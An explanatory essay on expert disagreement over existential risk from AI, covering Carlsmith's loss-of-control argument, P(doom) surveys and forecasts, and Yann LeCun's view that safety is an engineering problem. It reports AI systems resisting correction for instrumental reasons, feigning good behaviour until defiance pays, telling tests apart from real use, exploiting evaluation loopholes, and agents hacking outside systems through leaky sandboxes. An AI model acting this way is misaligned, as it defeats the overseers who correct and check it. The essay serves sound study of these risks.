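# Expert disagreement over existential risk from AI, and Yann LeCun's view that it is a solvable engineering problem

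## What an existential threat from AI would be, and who disagrees about it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI will cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently unable to control its own future. Alan Turing wrote in 1951, before the technology existed, that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. More recently, the scientists who built modern AI have begun to disagree publicly about the risk.

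Three of the experts who disagree, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on neural networks, the technique behind modern AI. Journalists often call them the "godfathers of A.I." (Fortune, 2023). Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, signed a public warning that AI could cause human extinction. Bengio, of the University of Montreal, also signed it and chairs the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment that governments initiated at an AI Safety Summit. LeCun, who led AI research at Meta when the warning came out, did not sign it. He thinks making AI safe is an engineering problem that good design will solve. All three know neural networks about as well as anyone, so a gap in technical knowledge probably doesn't explain their disagreement.

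A large language model (LLM), such as the kind ChatGPT runs on, is a neural network that developers train to predict text and then usually train further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, such as booking a whole trip rather than only suggesting hotels. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, although writers use the term loosely. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, and a misaligned system pursues something else.

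### Extinction, disempowerment and harm that people can recover from

The standard definition of existential risk comes from a philosophy paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012). Under this definition, a risk is existential if it threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life early or permanently destroy most of what that life could have become. Bostrom graded risks by severity and by scope, meaning how many people and generations they affect. "Endurable" harm is serious but leaves lives worth living, while "crushing" harm kills people or drastically and permanently reduces their quality of life. An existential risk is crushing and affects all, or almost all, future generations.

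That is a very high bar. The two world wars and the Spanish flu do not meet it, and Bostrom observed that they barely show on a graph of world population over the century. He borrowed a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see a bigger difference between peace and the 99% war than between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far bigger, because survivors could carry on a history that might last another billion years. The distinction can be useful even to people who doubt his way of valuing the future. A disaster worse than any in recorded history would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild, and neither would an AI failure that disabled banks and power grids for a year.

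Extinction is only one of the four classes of existential risk that Bostrom listed. In the other three, intelligent life survives at first, but it stagnates permanently, reaches advanced technology in a badly flawed form, or does well for a time and then ruins its prospects. The Future of Humanity Institute (2015), the Oxford group where Bostrom worked, conceded that "existential risk" is jargon and that "extinction risk" is sometimes the better phrase because everyone understands it. The distinction matters for AI, though, because people might go on living, even comfortably, in a world whose course they could no longer change. Chimpanzees are in roughly that position. Many are alive, and no single human rules the planet, but what happens to them depends mostly on what humans decide.

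Whether that outcome would be a catastrophe is open to argument. Someone who expected machines to do wonderful things with the world might not mourn the loss of human power at all. Greaves (2023) surveyed the candidate definitions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* and found that it is not completely clear what the term means. One open question is whether to define it by lost potential or by a fall in the expected value of the future. In the dispute over AI, people mostly use a more concrete definition, which is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's power over its future.

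### Three routes to catastrophe

AI could lead to such an outcome in at least three ways, and people who argue about "the risk" often mean different ones.

*Loss of control.* In this scenario, AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the scenarios experts usually discuss require systems that can undermine human control and that use this ability, either because somebody designed them to or because a technical fault produced unintended behaviour. Some experts considered this implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought the chance modest but the stakes high enough to justify attention. The 2026 edition, using evidence published before December 2025, judged that the systems of that time lacked the necessary capabilities. It also reported that models had become more likely to distinguish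 tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, which makes dangerous abilities easier to miss.

Losing control of an AI system need not be an existential catastrophe. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) states that even an irreversible loss of control over some systems is "not necessarily catastrophic". A program that copied itself across the internet and could not be removed would be only a nuisance if it did little else.

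In *deliberate misuse*, a person wants to cause harm and the AI helps, working as that person intends. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes scams, blackmail and cyberattacks that are already happening, nearly all of them harms from which societies recover. An existential catastrophe would require something like an engineered pathogen that killed almost everyone, or a regime that used AI surveillance to make its rule unbreakable. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. It remains hard to assess how much the difficulty of obtaining materials still holds novices back.

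*Gradual loss of human influence.* *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence over economies, states and cultures without a malicious actor or an AI rebellion. It argues that these systems serve human interests partly because they cannot run without people. In the United States, wages have made up about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. Firms therefore need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, firms that insist on human decision-makers lose to firms that do not. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to act on what its citizens want. Companies can then spend their new wealth on lobbying and persuasion, which weakens people's political and cultural means of resisting.

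Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps richer than today, but their share of economic influence shrinks towards nothing. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford land, energy and food because machines can outbid them. They argue that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent either, since every system might be doing what its owner asked.

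This route has its own critics. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) finds that the mechanisms behind such gradual scenarios share the assumption that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. But a society whose institutions were decaying might also find it harder to build chip factories and train new models, so the process could stall before it became permanent.

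The boundaries between the routes are also unclear. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes in "loss of control" both AI systems actively undermining human control and people passively ceding it, so much of the gradual route falls under the term. In the best-known argument about AI risk, loss of control means only that people can no longer correct or stop particular AI systems that are working against them.

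### The argument for loss of control

The most careful statement of that argument is by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who wrote it for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, used six premises, and *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) later restated them as simpler claims. For most purposes four will do:

1. People can build AI systems that are capable enough, and goal-directed enough, to compete with humans for power.
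2. The goals of some of these systems may differ from what people intend.
3. A capable agent with such goals would have reason to resist correction.
4. People might fail to stop it.

If all four hold, AI systems could end up with power that humans cannot take back. Carlsmith stated as a separate premise that this would be an existential catastrophe. In the short version, the definition above covers that claim.

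Carlsmith used "such AI" to mean a system that outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. The system also makes and carries out plans, using a model of the world good enough to represent the effects of gaining or losing power over people. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, makes plans, but its model covers only the game. The kind of system Carlsmith described could predict, about as well as a person can, what would happen if somebody tried to switch it off. It need not be superintelligent, or even an AGI. Carlsmith also thought it uncertain whether anyone would have strong reasons to build such systems, since an economy might run well on specialised tools that never plan in this way.

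The claim about goals rests on how developers make AI. They search for a neural network that scores well on some measure of behaviour, rather than writing its goals directly, and a network can score well for reasons other than the ones they hoped for. Carlsmith asks whether systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that would do so but still look attractive enough to release.

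People who expect a machine with the wrong goal to resist correction, rather than just do its job badly, usually cite instrumental convergence. This is the thesis that many different final goals give an agent the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. A machine could therefore resist correction without hating anyone. Carlsmith thinks this makes the danger different from ordinary industrial accidents, because the machine could plan to defeat the people trying to correct it, whereas radioactive contamination is only hard to clean up.

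Carlsmith thought people might be able to stop such a system. He found it plausible that AI systems would steal money or seize infrastructure, and that people would contain them and then respond with product recalls, new laws and treaties. He pointed to the retreat from nuclear power after accidents, and to the general avoidance of human cloning, as signs that societies can turn down a technology. But he also saw ways that correction could fail. Capabilities could rise faster than institutions can react. Safer systems might cost more or do less, so that careful developers fall behind careless ones. A misaligned system might behave well for years, until open defiance was worth the risk. One of his premises is that AI failures cause more than a trillion dollars of damage, which would be terrible but recoverable. A separate premise is that the problem then grows until it disempowers nearly everyone,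 which would be an existential catastrophe.

The argument needs all four premises, so rejecting any one of them blocks it. LeCun rejects the third because he thinks a machine will have no urge to preserve itself unless somebody builds one in. Even if he is right, a terrorist with an AI that understands virology is as dangerous as before, partly because the AI obeys. The gradual scenario also remains possible, because it doesn't involve machines resisting people. Much the same is true if someone rejects premise 2 because they expect engineers to get the goals right, or premise 4 because they expect people to be able to switch off any system that misbehaves. In the gradual scenario, the off switch may work perfectly, but whoever uses it loses business to competitors who don't.

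Rejecting premise 1 has wider effects, which depend on the reason for rejecting it. Someone who thinks AI will become very able but will never plan like an agent has answered the loss-of-control argument, but not the arguments about the gradual route or misuse. Someone who thinks AI will never match people at most kinds of work has also answered most of the argument for the gradual route, which depends on machines outcompeting people in nearly every role. Misuse would still be a threat, since it would only take a narrow system that was good at designing pathogens.

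Showing that one of an argument's premises is false also doesn't show that its conclusion is false. Carlsmith pointed out that this kind of dangerous system could appear even if some of his premises were false, for instance if a laboratory built one out of scientific curiosity without a strong commercial incentive. He therefore regarded the product of his premises' probabilities as a lower bound on the probability of this type of catastrophe. That product was about 5% by 2070 in the original and over 10% in a later note.

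### The 2023 Statement on AI Risk

The disagreement among the three laureates became public on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released its *Statement on AI Risk*. The one-sentence statement declares that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. A short preamble explains that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement is meant to make this easier.

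Hinton and Bengio head the list of signatories. The heads of three leading AI companies also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. So did Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, and specialists in pandemics, climate and nuclear technology. Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, put the number of signatories at more than 350. The Center's own *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) said that leaders from Meta had not signed, and The New York Times, in *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* (2023), noted that LeCun was not among the signatories that day.

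The Statement commits its signatories to less than the headlines suggested. Two months earlier, more than 1,000 people had signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training the most powerful systems for six months, but the Statement proposes no pause or any other policy. It also doesn't specify when or how extinction would happen, or how likely it is. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* notes that the Statement does not explicitly refer to loss of control. A biosecurity expert could sign it with engineered pathogens in mind. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who signed, later published one of the main accounts of how AI could gradually cause an existential catastrophe. The Statement mentions only extinction, so it leaves out the case in which people survive but no longer hold power.

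The list of signatories shows that many eminent researchers, including people who run the companies building AI, were willing to treat extinction as a serious possibility. It can't be used to estimate what share of the field agrees with them, because nobody recorded how many researchers saw the sentence and declined to sign.

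## What experts estimate, and what their numbers mean

Researchers often use "P(doom)" for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The term started as a dark joke on internet forums and spread in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. Published figures run from under 0.01% to over 99.9%. Some of that range reflects real disagreement, and some comes from people answering different questions. One person may mean extinction within ten years, while another may mean any very bad outcome at any time.

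### Surveys of machine-learning researchers

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is the closest thing to a count of how many researchers share the concern behind the *Statement on AI Risk*. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the survey since 2016 among people who publish at the main AI conferences, most of whom are not safety specialists. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in the latest wave.

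*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 wave of the survey, in which about 15% of the researchers invited took part. Grace's team asked participants what probability they put on "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Among the 1,321 people who answered, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The question had no end date, so it covered such outcomes whether they came this century or much later.

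That was one of four questions about the worst outcomes. Three asked directly about extinction or disempowerment, and the other asked about the overall value of the future, according to AI Impacts' summary. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists three of the medians as 5% and one as 10%. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

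Many respondents in Grace and colleagues' survey were uncertain whether human-level AI would turn out well or badly. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones.

AI Impacts collected the next set of answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the details. The team emailed 19,874 researchers who had published in 2023 at any of six leading venues, and 2,052 (10%) replied. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 responses. On the same general question, the median was now 10% and the mean 18.3%. The 1,489 answers to three versions of the question, pooled together, had a mean of 18.2%. Of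 those respondents, 51% gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. A Czech report, Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, reports the same median and a mean of 18%.

The median doubled in a year, probably without a big change in opinion. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and few pick anything between 5% and 10%, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when the share of people answering 10% or more rises from 45% to 51%. The mean rose by only about two percentage points.

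These researchers also worried more about other risks than about extinction. In the 2024 wave, 83% thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, while 46% thought the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk when asked an open question about their main worry. The two findings can both be true, because the studies used different samples and methods, and someone can take an extreme risk seriously while worrying more often about something else. Still, it would be odd for someone who really believed humanity had a 10% chance of ending to worry more about deepfakes. Perhaps many respondents were thinking of a distant century, or chose a number more to express unease than to give a worked-out forecast.

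The respondents also disagreed about policy. When asked which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster, 29% chose the current pace and 34% chose slower. They agreed more about safety research, which 72% wanted to see increased.

### Forecasters and specialists

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, asked about more precisely defined events in its Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The tournament, described in the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, brought together subject specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. For AI, extinction meant a human population below 5,000. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause this by 2100 was 0.38% among 88 superforecasters and 3%,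 about eight times as high, among 29 AI specialists.

It is hard to pay people for accurate forecasts of extinction, because nobody would be alive to receive the money if it happened. For the long-range questions, the institute therefore used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards participants for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. This gives participants a reason to think hard, but it cannot show that the group is right.

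The Forecasting Research Institute later set up a smaller project with 22 people whom it chose because they disagreed. It reports that the concerned group put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The first estimate is more than 160 times the second, even though everyone in the project had thought about the question. These figures don't show how common either view is.

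Since 2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in which 339 experts from industry, academia and policy make forecasts every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked them about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of people alive within a five-year period. The tournament had used nearly the same definition, so the two sets of medians can be compared. The 2026 figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

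| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. An expert's overall estimate therefore depends on how likely they think rapid progress is. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress is riskier because governments and societies have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill as much as a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

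The panel's median estimate for 2100 is lower than the 2022 specialists', even in the rapid scenario. The two groups were recruited differently, and the newer one includes people from well outside AI research, so the difference doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

None of the figures in the table is a P(doom), if "doom" means existential catastrophe, because humanity might recover from losing a tenth of its people, about 800 million. The figures also leave out disempowerment without mass deaths.

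Specialists and superforecasters seem to disagree mostly about extreme outcomes. In 2026 the institute also asked about a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median estimate was 70% among superforecasters, 62% among experts and 35% among the general public.

### Individual estimates

Estimates from well-known individuals get more attention than surveys, and they are much harder to compare.

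Several recent estimates date from September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, backed him in a post on X, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reported that Hinton then told the BBC that 10% was not an unreasonable estimate. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* included an estimate from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who called his own figure "ridiculously high". Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) included two higher estimates, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Marcus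 Williams of OpenAI.

| Person | Estimate | Event | Period and conditions | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | 99.9% or more | AI ends humanity | 100 years | 2024 |
| Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | No percentage; "everyone dies" | Human extinction | No period; if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods | 2025 |
| Marcus Williams | 70% (reported) | Human extinction | Three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | September 2026 |
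| Geoffrey Irving | About 50% | Human extinction | No period given | 2026 |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | No period given | September 2025 |
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | Human extinction | Ten years | September 2026 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% "not unreasonable" | AI kills all humans | Ten years | September 2026 |
| Neel Nanda | At least 10% | Human extinction | No period given | 2026 |
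| Yann LeCun | Under 0.01% | AI wipes out humanity | No period given | Reported April 2024 |

Only Hubinger and Hinton answered the same question over the same period. Even their estimates may not be independent, since Hinton was endorsing a number already in the news. He added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it."

Amodei's 25% is not necessarily more pessimistic than Hubinger's 10%. Amodei's phrase "really, really badly" could include a permanent dictatorship or a war that people survive, and he set no deadline in his interview with Axios. Williams's 70% applies only if governments and companies do nothing to slow down, so someone who expected them to act could agree with him and still give a low overall figure. Soares's claim is also conditional, so he could in principle be optimistic about a world that banned the technology.

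Hubinger's figure covers only a decade, so it can't be compared with the AI Impacts median of 10%, which has no deadline. If the risk of extinction were 10% in every decade, the total risk by 2100 would be about 54% (1 − 0.9^7.4). If the risk were instead concentrated in the few years when AI first overtakes people, 10% in the next decade could be nearly all of it. Hubinger's figure is compatible with either pattern. The Los Angeles Times quoted him as saying "within the next decade", but the article's opening summary has "this decade", which would cut the period from ten years to about four.

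LeCun said AI was less likely than an asteroid to wipe out humanity. He meant that the risk is too small to plan around, and his 0.01% figure is not a measurement. He bases his view on how engineers design machines, and the number adds little to that argument.

One person can also give several estimates. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, gave 5% to 50% in October 2026, depending on what counts as doom. In June 2024, Hinton said his own impression was over 50%, but he lowered it to between 10% and 20% to account for other experts' views. Quoting only one of Hinton's figures can make him sound either alarmed or moderate.

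Bengio is one of the few experts who have explained how they reached their estimate. He told ABC News in July 2023 that his was about 20%. His inputs included a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade, and a more than 50% chance that either AI or people would then turn the technology against humanity on a large scale. Multiplying those two gives more than 25%, so he was presumably rounding or weighing other factors too. Because he gave his inputs, critics can say which one they think is wrong.

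### What distorts the figures

The wording of a question can change experts' estimates. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median estimate was 10% when the question asked about extinction or disempowerment resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI, but 5% when it asked about extinction or disempowerment from AI by any route. The first outcome is included in the second, so it can't be more likely. Different respondents saw the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but mentioning a cause seems to have made the danger easier to imagine.

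Estimated dates also change with the question. In the 2024 wave, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain, and Portfolio reports that AI Impacts' own researchers aren't sure why it is so large.

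The wording of a question especially affects the estimates of people who don't work with small probabilities. When the tournament's organisers surveyed the public about existential risk, the median estimate was 5% under one phrasing and 1 in 15 million under another.

Estimates also differ in what they count as a disaster. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round survey of 272 experts in late 2025. For 18 of the 24 risks they rated, the experts judged a catastrophic outcome more than 10% likely within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. But "catastrophic" included any outcome with more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, which is roughly the damage Hurricane Katrina did in 2005. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* printed the study's 10% a few lines below Hinton's 10%, and readers could easily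 mistake them for the same claim.

Critics of the AI Impacts surveys have mostly focused on who answers. A reader commenting on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may never have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had. The reader credited Grace's team with trying to limit the problem. In the 2024 wave, the 51% who put the risk at 10% or more were about 760 people, less than 4% of those invited. If everyone who ignored the email thought the risk negligible, the true share would be under 4%. That is very unlikely, but the survey data can't rule it out.

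The bias could also be in the other direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. The effect on the risk figures is unclear, since someone who expects very powerful AI soon may be more hopeful about it or more afraid of it. AI Impacts also thinks its sample has too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less at the conferences it samples from.

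Interviews with insiders have a more obvious problem in how participants are selected. Irving and Nanda gave their estimates in a series of videos by Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk. Smartmania and Palisade itself both say that Palisade found people through its own contacts, that those who agreed to take part mostly had something to say, and that members of safety teams were over-represented.

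It is also unclear who counts as an expert. Someone who designs neural networks knows how they work, but the question also involves weapons, economics and how governments behave under pressure. Safety specialists have studied the arguments most closely, but many of them chose the job because they were already worried. Superforecasters have good records on questions that resolve within a year or two, which may or may not help with a question about 2100. The choice of whom to ask matters a great deal. Before the discussion at a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5%, on a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference from the survey's results partly to who chose to attend, and partly to changes in the question and more than two years of progress in AI.

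*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. Their typical answer was close to the human median, but they should not be counted as 241 additional estimates because, as the paper warns, their answers probably reflect published polls in their training data and choices their developers made.

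Experts' estimates are heavily skewed, so the mean can be much higher than the median. Suppose five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 90%. The median is the middle answer, 5%. The mean is 21.2%, although four of the five gave 10% or less. If the last researcher had answered 10% instead of 90%, the mean would have been 5.2% and the median would still have been 5%.

The median is the middle researcher's answer, so it doesn't reflect how worried the most worried researchers are. The mean does, and it is the natural choice for someone who thinks each of the five is equally likely to be right. But differences between very low estimates barely change the mean. A sceptic who says 0.001% and one who says 1% disagree by a factor of a thousand, yet swapping one for the other would change the mean of five answers by about 0.2 percentage points. A journalist can get a scary headline from the 2024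 wave's mean of 18%, or a calmer one from the 2023 wave's median of 5%.

News reports often misrepresented even the lower estimate. In January 2024, headlines announced that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, according to *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, a Scientific American article critical of the survey. But the question covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, and 5% was the median of widely varying answers, not a consensus.

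### Whether P(doom) means anything

Some critics think better surveys would not help, because the estimates have no solid basis. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of millions of houses, but there is no such record of civilisations that built superintelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* similarly argues that experts cannot have a track record on AGI, so they cannot learn whether an estimate of 10% should have been 1%.

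The Breakthrough Journal published a broader attack in November 2026. Its two writers say they have no special knowledge of AI, but they have spent much of their careers studying predictions of environmental collapse. That taught them to examine how a disaster is supposed to happen and the assumptions behind any precise-looking probability. In their experience, new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and the useful remedies are less sweeping.

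They also object to making extinction the test. Their example is a 2025 study in which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, looked for ways AI could kill everyone. RAND ruled out nuclear war because there aren't enough working warheads, although such a war could kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people. It thought AI might cause extinction by secretly making powerful greenhouse gases on a huge scale. The writers wonder why an AI that could take over that much industry couldn't also make more warheads. They would rather focus on catastrophes short of extinction, especially those that people might cause using AI.

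This is a good criticism of a bare percentage in a headline, but a weaker one of the better surveys, which already do some of what the writers want. The Forecasting Research Institute asks about deaths on a stated scale by a stated date, and publishes the forecasters' reasons. Requiring a pathway also has the drawback of favouring dangers that people can already describe. If AI became more capable than people, some of what it could do might not be on anyone's list. That argument could be used to defend any prediction of doom, though, and I think this objection succeeds against a claim as strong as Yampolskiy's 99.9%.

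The main defence of these numbers is that people who make decisions already rely on estimates, stated or not. Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute made this case in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He said that people debating policy assume the risks are big enough to matter, but hardly anyone says what figure they are starting from. He said of the experts and the forecasters, "They might both be wrong, but we can at least start from here." A reader who disagrees with a published number can then explain what its supporters have missed.

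People with very different estimates of P(doom) can still agree on some policies. Suppose a safety rule would cut the risk of human extinction by a tenth. If the risk is 10%, the rule removes one percentage point, which for a population of 8 billion is an average of 80 million lives saved. If the risk is 0.01%, the average is 80,000 lives. A cheap rule might be worth having in either case, but a very expensive one perhaps only in the first.

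An estimate can also mislead in this calculation, because the stakes are so large that almost any invented probability produces an impressive result. The "tenth" is as much a guess as the 10%. A government that relied on the calculation would still need evidence that the rule works.

Forecasts on nearer and narrower questions are easier to check. In the 2026 panel, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute decided this didn't count because the models had already been released. The institute has since checked the short-range predictions from its 2022 tournament. A good score on such questions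 is some reason to trust a forecaster's judgement, but it is weak evidence about a catastrophe that has never happened.

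## What LeCun means by an engineering problem

LeCun has made his case mostly in interviews, talks and posts, so any full version of it has to come from many short remarks.

### His statements since 2023

In June 2023, about two weeks after the *Statement on AI Risk* came out, LeCun told the BBC that the idea of an existential threat from AI was "preposterously ridiculous". Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, reported the remark alongside the much gloomier views of business leaders. LeCun called the fear of an AI takeover "a projection of human nature on machines", according to Digital Trends' *AI 'godfather' says fears of existential threat are overblown*. TechSpot quoted him around the same time as saying, "if you realize it's not safe you just don't build it."

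In an interview that year, TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he called safety "a complicated engineering problem that we haven't even begun to solve", because nobody had a good design for a superintelligent system. He compared the situation to aviation before safe jet travel. Anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to blow up, he said, but designing a reliable one takes expertise, and airliners became safe through decades of careful work. A list of imaginable disasters therefore proves little about a machine that engineers haven't designed yet. But without a design, LeCun can't show that the machine would be safe either.

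When LeCun spoke to TIME again in January 2024, he agreed that there are "millions of ways to build AI that would be bad, dangerous, useless", but he thought the important question was whether there was a way for it to go right. He expected "a long, arduous process" of building more powerful systems with guardrails, which are limits that engineers build into the system. He said current models gave would-be makers of biological weapons nothing they couldn't find on Google, but "future systems are a different story".

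In July 2025, while still at Meta, LeCun spoke at the AI for Good summit. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), a transcript with a written summary, reports that he expected future systems to be "safe by construction" but admitted that designing the guardrails was "not a solved problem". He later left Meta and founded AMI Labs, which works on an alternative to LLMs. At a trade fair in Paris in June 2026, he objected to the US suspension of foreign access to two Anthropic models, saying "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no", according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026).

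His most sweeping remarks came that autumn, after a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems. The best known was in July, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a Fortune interview, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun said he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The "zero concerns" in the headline were about the incidents, which he called "totally preventable". He said the agents had done what people asked of them, and he blamed their "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the isolated computing environments meant to keep a system under test from reaching anything outside.

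On 12 October, LeCun told reporters in Seoul that an AI takeover was science fiction and that he opposed calls to slow development, according to the South Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). On 22 November, he was still accusing Anthropic's Dario Amodei of hyping the dangers, according to NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit*.

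LeCun does see dangers in AI. At the 2025 summit he said the biggest was that AI assistants from a few companies would mediate everything people read. De Agostini (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* that he worries less about extinction than about regulatory capture, in which dominant firms shape the rules to keep smaller rivals out. These fears partly resemble the gradual route to disempowerment, but LeCun thinks openly shared models can prevent the outcome he describes.

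### What changed and what didn't

LeCun has consistently said since 2023 that current systems pose no existential threat, that LLMs won't reach human-level intelligence, and that good design can make more capable machines safe. He has also kept comparing AI to aviation, though his claims have become bolder. In 2023 he used jets to explain why safety takes decades of work. In Seoul he said that AI development with proper safety standards would be safer than building jets.

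His description of what LLMs can do has changed more. In January 2024 he said they couldn't invent new things and mostly repeated their training data. By June 2026 he was calling them superhuman at translation and some coding, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, and in Seoul he said that AI only replays existing knowledge, except in mathematics and software. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he was still critical in April, when he opened a point with "AI sucks" and said that fluent language fools people into thinking the systems are smart. In October 2025 he predicted that existing LLMs would be obsolete within five years, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Professor Yann LeCun*.

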